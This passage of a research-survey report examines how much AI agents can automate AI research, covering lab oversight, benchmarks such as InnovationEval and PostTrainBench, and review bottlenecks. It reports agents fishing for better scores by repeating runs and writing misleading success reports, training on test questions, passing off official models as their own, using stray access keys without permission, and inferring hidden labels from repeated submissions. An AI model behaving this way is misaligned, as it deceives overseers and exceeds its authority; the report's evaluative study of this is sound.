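For the rest, agents can reasonably build, run and score the tests, while a person reads the transcripts that the judge scores highest. In the experiment by Treutlein and colleagues, one person did this reading for five models in two hours, so evaluation may soon need very few staff. But he was useful partly because he hadn't trained the models, whereas a single operator would be reading the results for a model she had trained.

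## What people still decide, correct and approve

People at the labs still read the most suspicious transcripts, choose what to work on, correct agents partway through tasks, and approve steps where a mistake would be expensive or dangerous. Agents are getting better at making choices and need fewer corrections than they used to, but a lab can require a person's approval however good its agents become.

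### Choosing what to work on

New engineers at Anthropic usually get tasks that someone else has specified, such as fixing an export button. With more experience, they get a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and work out the method themselves. The most senior staff decide what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic reports that Claude can work out how to solve an underspecified problem, but that its judgement about which goals to pursue still has large gaps.

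OpenAI's agents also did little high-level planning, at least until the summer, when OpenAI says it was still a "minimal fraction" of their tokens. The staff interviews in the company's November report are better evidence than token counts. Researchers credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. According to The Rundown AI, the interviewees still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", and one had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last.

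It is hard to tell how big a change this was. Agents may have contributed ideas to GPT-6 Astra that weren't in the sample. And "helped generate" could mean that an agent proposed a new way to train, or only that it drew a plot in which a researcher recognised a pattern that mattered.

### Picking the next step

Anthropic used 129 research detours to test a smaller kind of choice, what to do next in the middle of an investigation. The detours came from sessions between January and March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. The Claude judge rated the next step suggested by Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, as better than the researcher's 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview, the best in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

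The sample favours the models because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement. To see how much this could matter, suppose a model suggests a good step with probability q and otherwise suggests one about as bad as the researcher's. If the judge always prefers a good step to a bad one and picks at random between two bad ones, the model wins with probability q + (1 − q)/2. A model that never suggested a good step would still win half the time. On these assumptions, the 51% win rate corresponds to good suggestions in only 2% of cases, and the 64% win rate to good suggestions in 28%. A second researcher who came fresh to the same 129 moments would probably also beat the first more than half the time, but Anthropic doesn't report such a comparison.

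Anthropic says that this isn't a like-for-like comparison and uses the researcher's choice as a baseline for comparing models over time. The test is more convincing for that purpose because all the models were tested on the same moments, so the selection can't explain why Mythos Preview won about 17 more comparisons than Opus 4.5. But these results don't justify letting the model overrule researchers in general, because nobody knows in advance which of the researchers' choices will turn out to be detours. It would be safer to have the model suggest an alternative whenever a session seems stuck.

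### Inventing a training method

Coming up with a new method is much harder than choosing the next step. Epoch AI tested this with InnovationEval, in which an agent must invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper it has never seen. The paper in the first test introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU hours and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access. They had to think of ideas, implement them and analyse the results until they succeeded or gave up.

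Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO's improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of it, but also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar running times and counted only the gain from the method itself, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

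Both agents nevertheless wrote reports that implied success. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a useless method look better by luck. If scores from identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, for example, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Both models acknowledged in their transcripts that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A lab that used such agents would need somebody to look beyond the reports and check every result.

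GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out while the test was under way, and both showed signs of having memorised the SDPO paper, but they still scored below it. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning where the method came from. Fable 5.1 also tried to build it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that agents have trouble both generating ideas and carrying them out.

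The 15% compares agents with SDPO, a published success that most human researchers with the same budget probably wouldn't match. It therefore measures how far agents are from a project that went well, not from a typical one. Agents look far better against an easier target. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude agents the problem of training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. The score was the share of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing, although the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents designed every experiment, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric.

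### Two open-ended research projects

Some research questions have no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two such questions. Each was the central question of a paper submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. For each question, an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional GPU credits and full web access to try to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The original paper's authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would any other submission.

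Kirgis and colleagues chose these reviewers because they had spent months on the same question. Ordinary conference reviewers are much less reliable. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and 2021, the results suggested that repeating the process would reject about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances.

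The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents understood the questions and proposed directions much like the authors' own. They then tested their ideas on small datasets, some synthetic, and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterward. They finished with hours left and more than half of the $3,000 budget unspent.

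The agents had instructions to get reviews from other AI systems, and in dozens of rounds this self-review never recommended acceptance. Many of the problems that the authors later pointed out were already in the AI reviews, but the agents usually responded by adding caveats to the text when they needed a better experiment. A supervisor who read the first of those reviews might have told the agent to start again with real data. This would have taken a few minutes, but she would have needed to know what a convincing experiment in the field looks like.

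Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Neither bias seems large enough to explain scores this low, particularly since both papers broke the conference's formatting rules. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex and saw nearly all the same failures, so the fault probably wasn't specific to one model or the software around it, though newer models may do better.

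How much this weakness matters depends on how AI progress happens. Anthropic argues that important new ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, a few people could choose the directions and agents could do most of the rest. InnovationEval gives some reason to doubt that agents could do this work. They did badly at improving a training method on a fixed set of measures, which is close to the incremental work Anthropic describes.

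### How often people have to step in

An agent that can't be trusted to choose a direction can still be useful if a person corrects it in time. The more often that person has to step in, the more of their time this takes. OpenAI estimates the share of delegated research tasks that agents complete without intervention, grouped by how long each task would take a person.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
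|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate on the longer tasks nearly tripled between March and October, but the share of tasks left for people to correct or write off fell by only a quarter. A researcher who handed over ten of these tasks a day would have had to deal with 8.7 of them in March and 6.5 in October. The same gain in success rate removes a larger share of this work when the rate is already high, so going from 80% to 90% would halve it.

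Agents complete many of the remaining tasks with some help. OpenAI reported in September that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. The overall success rate was therefore more than twice the unassisted rate. If the same were true in March, when the unassisted rate for the longer tasks was 13%, agents and people together would have completed at least 26% of them. However, OpenAI changed its method between the two reports, so the figures aren't exactly comparable.

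A count of interventions also gives a one-line correction the same weight as a takeover that lasts all afternoon. Someone directing a whole pipeline could probably handle forty one-line corrections a day but not five takeovers, especially if each required her to learn how a different part of the system works.

Anthropic reports a 76% success rate for the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. This rate also counts only sessions that needed no corrections. But Anthropic sorts tasks by how well specified they are, while OpenAI sorts them by length, and an open-ended question can take only twenty minutes. Comparing Anthropic's 76% with OpenAI's 46% therefore does little to show which company has the better agents.

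Mistakes that nobody notices can count as successes in both companies' figures. They are probably more common on open-ended tasks, where both the engineer and the Claude judge have difficulty telling what the answer looks like.

The rate at which Anthropic's staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude has fallen steadily for a year. Better models are the most likely cause, but the rate would also fall if staff paid less attention. Suppose an agent goes wrong in 40% of sessions. An engineer who watches closely and catches three quarters of the errors will intervene in 30% of sessions. If she starts running four agents at once and catches only half, she will intervene in 20%, even though the agents have not improved.

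### Easier tasks or better agents

Success rates also change when people change what they delegate. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI gave this warning about its own trend, since its researchers may have delegated different work in October than in March. Sorting the tasks by length only partly solves the problem, because tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. Agents' unassisted success ranges from 79% at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing inference and serving code.

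In this invented example, every task would take a person two to four hours. Agents succeed at 60% of routine tasks and 10% of hard ones throughout, and only the proportion of routine to hard tasks changes.

| Month | Routine tasks | Hard tasks | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 26 | 74 | 23% |
| October | 72 | 28 | 46% |

The overall rate in the table doubles, as OpenAI's did, even though the agents haven't improved. It rises only because the researchers have learned what not to delegate. This is still useful to the lab, but it doesn't show whether agents will soon be able to do the hard tasks.

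As agents get better, researchers may also give them harder problems, which lowers the success rate and hides some of the improvement. OpenAI said in September that its researchers were delegating more high-level and long-running tasks over time. This makes it unlikely that easier work explains the whole rise from 23% to 46%, and the true improvement could be larger. A lab could measure it by saving a few hundred tasks and giving them to each new model.

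### Who approves a model

OpenAI says that people decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Under the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets rules for dangerous capabilities, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model with a "High" capability in an area such as cybersecurity until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A "Critical" capability also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release the model.

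OpenAI applied the stricter rule in 2026. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, designates Astra the company's first Critical model in cybersecurity because, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The 7 August restrictions on Astra research came more than three weeks earlier, so the approval process can affect research well before the company reaches a final judgement.

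OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes controls for three stages and requires a review before a model moves to the next stage.

| Stage | Main controls |
|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments with no internet connection during training |
| Use by OpenAI's staff | Alignment tests and close monitoring of the model's behaviour |
| Release | Protections against misuse and misalignment at scale |

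At OpenAI, a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. When a person orders a halt, the system can stop the model's output within 35 seconds. Speed matters because an agent can run many commands while an engineer reads an alert.

OpenAI also wants reviews during training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence that the risks are acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration at the time and acknowledged that such arguments are harder to make for AI models, because each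 new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. By November it had begun to use safety cases.

These approvals don't depend on how many people did the work. If agents built an entire model at one researcher's request, the Safety Advisory Group would still have to consider it. But the group looks for dangerous capabilities, and the model that leaves out one company's invoices has none. The alignment tests run before staff use the model would probably miss the problem too. The framework is also a weak check on the company's leaders, who can reject the group's recommendations and answer only to the board.

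Outside assessors could help with both problems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from a secure space on site. These assessors don't report to the researcher who trained the model or to the executive who wants to release it. But their job is to evaluate, and OpenAI still makes the decision under the Preparedness Framework.

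### Whether people can keep up with the checking

The Rundown AI describes OpenAI's October figure as an average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, which comes to 45.6 hours of agent activity. A researcher who spent a whole eight-hour day reviewing it would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour of activity. Much of this activity, such as waiting for a job to finish, needs no review. But more than two thirds of the researchers had average daily peaks of at least four agents at once, so few of them can be following everything as it happens.

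Anthropic expects people to stop writing code entirely once Claude's code is as good as theirs, and warns that review will become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. Suppose a change used to take eight hours to write and two to review. If agents cut the writing time to zero, the same staff could produce at most five times as many changes. If reviewing an agent's change takes four hours because the reviewer has no colleague to ask about it, the limit falls to 2.5 times.

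Anthropic's engineers now merge eight times as many lines of code as in 2024, which already puts them past such a limit. If review took a fifth of their time in 2024, reading eight times as much code at the same pace would take 160% of their working day. Unless review took very little time in 2024, each line must now be getting less human attention. The automated reviewer partly compensates, but it would have missed about two thirds of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

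Research results may be harder to check than code, as OpenAI's mathematics results show. On 6 October the company published a large set of results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, and it made more corrections later in the month. These results were relatively easy to check, because many of the proofs came in a formal version that a computer can check line by line. No program can confirm in the same way that a new data mixture is better, or that an agent didn't repeat its experiment until it got a good result by chance. The Rundown AI suggests that labs may have to spend more time on replication and review as agents propose more improvements.

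Reviewers also need to understand the work, and they used to learn it by doing it. One Anthropic employee says that on some days everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". A reviewer in that position can still approve a change but is mostly trusting the agent. A lab could measure how common this is by planting known errors in agents' work and counting how many its reviewers catch.

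## Attempts to run the whole pipeline through agents

An agent that does one job well may still fail when several jobs depend on each other, because a bad score can then come from the data, the training settings or the test. Researchers have had agents carry out several linked steps in projects ranging from speeding up a small training program to building a language model from scratch. The agents have done best where people chose the goal, the scoring method and most of the set-up in advance.

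### Speeding up a small training program

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it tests how much the model can speed up a program that trains a small language model on a CPU. The faster program must still pass the same correctness checks. *Import AI 455*, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, gives the average results.

| Date | Model | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 2.9x |
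| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5x |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30x |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 52x |

Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a 4x speed-up. A 52x speed-up is slightly less than three successive 4x speed-ups (4³ = 64). If each fourfold gain took a person as long as the first, reaching 52x would take about 11 to 23 hours. Later gains are usually harder to find, so it would probably take longer.

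Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch uses a similar loop, in which an agent repeatedly changes a small training program and keeps the changes that help. METR mentions that it produced speed-ups in nanochat, Karpathy's small open-source chatbot project, but treats this as anecdotal. Such reports are hard to interpret without knowing how much the agent spent, how often it failed and how long a person would have needed.

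The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the shortest time, has a long record of human work to compare agents against. The hardware (eight H100 chips), the training text and the target loss of 3.28 are fixed, but contestants can change the network and the training method. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Some of their ideas were useful outside the contest. Muon, a method for updating a model's weights, first appeared in the third record, and developers later used it to train large models such as Kimi K2.

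Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. One of these agents, Station, discovered that the compiled program had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months. METR classifies none of the four contributions as deep, but says they look much like a random sample of recent human ones. METR also couldn't tell how closely people had directed the agents.

### What $10,000 of agent research buys

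METR then ran its own agents on the contest, starting from a record set in March 2026, to compare them with people on cost. Its measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which an agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The agent is more cost-effective below that budget, and people are above it. If A(x) is the agent's percentage speed-up after spending x dollars, and people need $2,500 for each 1%, the horizon is the value of x at which A(x) = x/2,500.

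The $2,500 is a rough estimate, based on about 16 hours of work for each 1% at $150 an hour. METR interviewed two leading contestants and had a language model estimate the effort behind each record. It left out the small cost of the contestants' chips. It also left out the work of outside researchers whose papers inspired some of the records, and that work may not have been small.

Six models each had up to $10,000 to spend over five days. The apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise when measured repeatedly, so their horizons were zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8, which had the longest, made training about 1.5% faster in total. METR estimates that $10,000 of human labour would have made it 4% faster.

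The horizon depends heavily on what human progress costs.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The contest's maintainer reviewed the two models' changes and would have accepted roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, which the model found by examining how long each training step took. But he described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and rejected some as brittle. For example, GPT-5.5 froze part of the network once the loss came within about 0.001 of the target, which helps to reach the target in this contest but is much less useful for training other models.

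METR compares such agents to apple pickers who can only reach the low branches. They quickly pick those apples, and sending them round again doesn't double the harvest. If agents' returns no longer fell faster than people's, the two cost curves would not cross, leaving no expenditure horizon to measure. METR notes that if this happened across all of frontier AI research, it would count as automation by many labs' definitions.

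The 52-fold speed-up and the 1.5% come from models of roughly the same generation. Much of the difference is probably due to the starting programs, since people had already put an estimated 1,650 hours into the NanoGPT records. A frontier lab's core training code has also had years of expert attention, so the 1.5% is probably the better guide there. But labs constantly write new code, and agents may find much larger savings in parts nobody has had time to optimise.

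### Post-training small models

PostTrainBench gives an agent an entire post-training project. The agent receives a base model with one to four billion parameters, one H100 chip, ten hours and a test on which it should improve the model. According to Epoch AI, the agent gets no starter code and no human help. It has to find or write the data, choose a training method, run the training and decide which version to submit. Pairing each of the four base models with each of the seven tests gives 28 projects.

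The agents' results are compared with those of the official version of each model, which its developer post-trained. *PostTrainBench* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the official versions. *TrainExplorer* (2026), from November, reports newer scores, including those of its own system, in which several agents share the work.

| Test | Base models | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | TrainExplorer with GLM-5.2 | Official versions |
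|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 1.5% | 94.4% | 92.0% | 85.0% |
| School mathematics | 20.4% | 69.5% | 78.5% | 87.0% |
| Writing short programs | 12.8% | 64.0% | 59.0% | 71.5% |
| Health questions | 9.5% | 27.4% | 30.9% | 43.3% |
| Writing | 1.3% | 26.4% | 34.7% | 70.2% |
| Weighted average of all seven | 7.5% | 36.2% | 39.0% | 51.1% |

In March the best agent closed about 36% of the gap between the base models and the official versions. GPT-5.6 Sol closes 66% and TrainExplorer 72%. The table includes neither OpenAI's GPT-6 models nor Anthropic's Fable models, so the best agents available now may do better.

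The comparison is unfair to both sides. The developers had far more time and computing power, but each had to produce one model that could do all of these tasks and many others, whereas an agent can train a separate model for each test. This probably helps explain why agents win at function calling, where a base model mainly has to learn a strict format. The scoring also hides some failures, because a trained model that does worse than its base model gets the base model's score, as Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*.

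Gao and colleagues also describe mistakes that frontier models repeatedly make in this work. Some agents misconfigure the marker that ends an answer, so the trained model keeps generating text after the answer should have ended. Others try one training recipe after another without reading any of the trained model's wrong answers, and some never submit the finished model in the required format.

People can prevent some of these mistakes by organising the work better. TrainExplorer gives its agents a library of more than 300 research papers and makes them change one component at a time, so they can tell what caused a change in the score. This raised GLM-5.2's average score from 31.7% in Claude Code to 39.0%. The agents switched to a different type of training strategy 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% in Claude Code.

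Developers can also train models to be better at training models. Gao and colleagues turned research papers and existing tests into 281 practice projects, recorded stronger models working on them, and used 324 of the best sessions to train a model with 35 billion parameters. That model's average score on PostTrainBench rose from 13.1% to 30.0%, slightly above GPT-5.5's 27.8% in the same set-up. If so few examples help this much, the recurring mistakes are probably not a lasting obstacle.

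Cheating may be harder to eliminate. Some agents in the original PostTrainBench experiments trained on the test questions, or downloaded the official model and submitted it as their own work. Others found access keys for commercial models and used them without permission to generate training data.

The invoice-query project, in which a lab improves one skill of an existing model, resembles a PostTrainBench task. A single operator could now hand most of the work to agents, although the resulting model might be worse than one from a skilled team. That lower quality might not matter much to someone who wanted to plant a hidden behaviour.

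### Fixing alignment failures

The same approach can make a model safer. Chen and colleagues had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, described its proposed method in a short paper and submitted the code to an AI monitor for approval. It then trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score from a separate evaluator and shared the result with the other agents.

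Each test measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closes. The score is the geometric mean of these shares across three to five tests, so a method that closes 90% of the gap on two tests and none on a third scores zero. Chen and colleagues report that the winning methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for exploiting flaws in a reward).

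For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop a method for the same tests. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour in model use, so running five for 6.4 hours would cost about $128, plus the cost of chips. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

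However, the researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could test about 150 methods for each failure and learn from every score. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed a check on the model's general abilities and scored above zero. A researcher might have fixed the problem with one more attempt. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, and suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for methods and people refine the results.

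Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas didn't help either. In 30 runs, agents that began with one human idea, which they could later abandon, did about as well as agents that chose their own direction. This comparison is more informative than the contest between people and agents, because both groups of agents could experiment. For failures with good tests, a lab may need people mainly to build those tests.

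The check on general abilities would reliably catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points, and the models' ability to follow precise instructions fell in all ten cases, by up to 12 points. The agents rarely cheated, and the cheating was mostly harmless. The monitors flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those cases the agent had only resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance.

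Chen and colleagues also tried the method on a much more capable model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, wrote the training data. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best dataset, with only 2,400 examples, brought the early Opus 4.8 to 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version. An agent can therefore do useful post-training on a frontier model, even one stronger than itself. But Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the score on this audit, while Anthropic's training also had to address problems the audit doesn't cover.

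### An open problem with a measurable goal

The agents had more freedom in Anthropic's weak-to-strong project, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. In the project, a weak model labels a strong model's training examples, with many mistakes. The weak model stands in for people, who will one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than they are.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and closed 23% of the gap between the weak teacher's accuracy and the accuracy the strong model could reach with correct labels. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days and closed 97%. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80% with correct labels, the researchers' result would correspond to 64.6% accuracy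 and the agents' to 79.4%.

Two people working eight hours a day for a week at $150 an hour would cost $16,800, compared with about $18,000 for the agents' 800 hours. The agents recovered about four times as much of the gap for a similar amount of money. The agents also started with the researchers' code and could invent new methods, while the researchers only tuned existing ones.

The agents worked best with a little direction. When all nine could choose freely, they soon converged on a few popular ideas and progressed more slowly, so the researchers gave each a different, deliberately vague area to explore. Giving them a fixed sequence of steps made the results worse, because the agents had to run full experiments on ideas that a quick test would have ruled out. TrainExplorer's success with a more structured process is largely compatible with these results, because it also widened the range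 of ideas the agents tried, and its main rule made their experiments easier to interpret.

None of the researchers predicted how the agents would cheat. The scoring system hid the correct answers but allowed unlimited submissions, so some agents worked out the labels by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score rose. On a related coding task, agents were supposed to judge programs with the weak teacher's help, but they ran the programs instead. After the researchers blocked the tricks they had discovered, the agents found others.

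Unlimited submissions also make the 97% less impressive, because the agents could keep whatever happened to score well on the test. Applying the methods to new tasks is a better check. The best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, according to Anthropic, as quoted by Import AI (2026). The coding result was still twice the human baseline. A second method worked in mathematics but failed in coding.

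Wen and colleagues then tried another of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training systems. The method estimates which of the weak teacher's labels are wrong by comparing them with the preferences the strong model has before training. It had recovered 78% of the gap in the small experiment, but on Sonnet 4 it improved the score by only half a point, which could have been noise. Sonnet 4's initial preferences were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers had tried only one simple way of measuring those preferences and suspect that a better one might have worked, so this failure doesn't prove that the idea can't work at scale.

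### Building a whole model: ZGCM-1

In September 2026, a team at the Zhongguancun Academy and an affiliated institute in China described using agents throughout the development of a language model. *ZGCM-1* (ZGCM Team, 2026) lists nine core contributors and 13 others. The team trained the 7.39-billion-parameter model from scratch on about 4.2 trillion tokens, then on another 600 billion tokens of more specialised material. The model has the highest average score on 14 reasoning tests among seven models of similar size, but it does noticeably worse than some of them on general knowledge.

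Each researcher directed agents across seven stages: data, network architecture, learning algorithms, experiments and monitoring, infrastructure, evaluation, and deployment. For data cleaning, a researcher set the quality requirements, and an agent wrote the filters, ran them, checked the results and revised the filters until the data met the requirements. Other agents launched training jobs and diagnosed failures from the logs. Some also investigated how the cluster's storage delivered data and adapted the training program to it, which made training substantially faster without human work.

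The researchers still decided what the agents should aim for. They discussed designs in meetings, where an AI system recorded their decisions and sent the resulting tasks to agents. They also checked samples of the data. Language models drafted many of the 2,503 questions in the team's main diagnostic test, while people defined the abilities to measure and approved which questions were included. The test runs in two to three minutes, so the agents could use it after almost any change.

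The nine core contributors rated how independently agents could work on 11 kinds of task, and the team then agreed on a level for each.

| Level | Tasks | What people do at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Experiments and monitoring; deployment | Set objectives and limits |
| 3 | The other seven | Approve consequential decisions |
| 2 | Network architecture; learning algorithms | Specify the procedure and deal with exceptions |

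These ratings are opinions from people who built the system, but the pattern matches the evidence from frontier labs, where agents are much better at watching runs than at inventing methods. The ratings measure independence, not productivity, so they can't show how many people the team would have needed without agents.

The team also relied on outsiders' work, taking most of its pretraining data from collections that others had already cleaned, using NVIDIA's software to run the training, and borrowing Muon from the NanoGPT contest. ZGCM-1 is therefore good evidence that a small group with agents can build a respectable model from public data and tools. A frontier lab can't rely on them as much, because it has to find improvements that nobody has published.

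### What changes at frontier scale

ZGCM-1 is tiny compared with a frontier model. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so at the speed the team reports, pretraining ZGCM-1 needed about 88,000 chip-hours. A cluster of 10,000 of the same chips could in principle have finished it in about nine hours. The table compares the cost of a single attempt in these projects with the cost of a hypothetical frontier run, assuming $2 per chip-hour for both.

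| One attempt | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT run (8 chips, 86 seconds) | 0.2 | $0.40 |
| Method in the alignment study (1 chip, 30 minutes) | 0.5 | $1 |
| PostTrainBench project (1 chip, 10 hours) | 10 | $20 |
| ZGCM-1 pretraining | 88,000 | $176,000 |
| Frontier run (10,000 chips, 30 days) | 7.2 million | $14.4 million |

Agents succeed in large part because each attempt costs little. Testing 150 methods in the alignment study cost about $150 in chip time. If each test needed 1,000 chips for a day, the same search would cost $7.2 million. A lab would then have to choose a handful of methods to test, and agents' failure to match a published technique in Epoch AI's InnovationEval suggests that they are still poor at making such choices.

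Labs already avoid much of this cost by experimenting on small models, and some results carry over to larger ones. Muon carried over, and the methods in the alignment study still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, but the weak-to-strong method did not carry over to Sonnet 4. METR points out that the value of a change to pretraining may only become clear after a lab has spent millions of dollars on compute. An agent that waits weeks for a result also has far fewer chances to learn from its mistakes, and a person who has seen several large runs go wrong may know things that no small experiment would reveal.

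Private infrastructure is probably a smaller obstacle. An agent trained on public code won't know a lab's internal tools, but the ZGCM team dealt with this by working with its agents to write instructions and interfaces for its cluster. Frontier labs can do the same, and can also train their models on their own code. Wen and colleagues mention a subtler difficulty, that a method must fit a company's existing systems and use its chips efficiently as well as raise a score.

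These experiments mostly avoided the problems of sharing chips by giving the agents their own. On a shared cluster, a longer search by one agent delays other people's work, and the score for that agent's project doesn't include the delay. Cheating could also do more damage at a frontier lab. An agent that used a stray access key in PostTrainBench could only spend someone else's money on training data. At a lab, a stray key might let an engineer's agent edit a colleague's evaluation, which would defeat the separation of duties without the engineer asking it to.

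## What researchers report, and how much faster the work goes

Researchers who work with agents every day know things that can't be learned from logs and line counts, such as whether an experiment was worth running. Several groups have asked them how much AI helps. Their estimates rose from about 1.5x in 2025 to 12x in an informal poll in October 2026. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Much of the dispute over productivity is about whether the poll result and METR's estimate can both be right.

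### Two years of asking researchers

In 2024 Epoch AI interviewed eight AI researchers about which parts of their work AI would automate. AI was doing little of that work at the time. The researchers correctly predicted that coding and debugging would be automated first, but they disagreed widely about the timing.

In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and conducted 53 interviews. Staff reported using Claude for about 60% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and being about 50% more productive, up from 20%. They also said that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. Most thought they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of their work.

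In the summer of 2025, Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 researchers at frontier labs and universities about the future. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks, though the academics were more sceptical than the lab staff about explosive growth. The interviews, published in 2026, are evidence of what researchers expect, but they don't show how much faster the researchers were working.

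Anthropic has also published estimates from its staff in system cards. *wunan's shortform* quotes an early example in which the median heavy user reported a 2x gain and the mean was above 3x. A mean that far above the median usually comes from a few very large answers. For example, if four people say 2x and one says 8x, the median is 2x and the mean is 3.2x.

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its staff, and the median respondent estimated that AI had quadrupled their output. A METR (2026) survey published in May asked separately about the speed and the value of people's work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but estimated that the value of their work had risen only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. On one question, respondents estimated a gain in value of 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and predicted 2.5x for March 2027. METR saw some reasons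 to doubt that the gains were this large, including its own staff's lower estimates.

OpenAI asked 101 respondents how much of their team's headcount they would trade for three months of frontier agents, and the median answer was 40%. If this means that six people with agents are worth ten without them, agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7. By the same reasoning, a fourfold gain would justify giving up 75% of the team.

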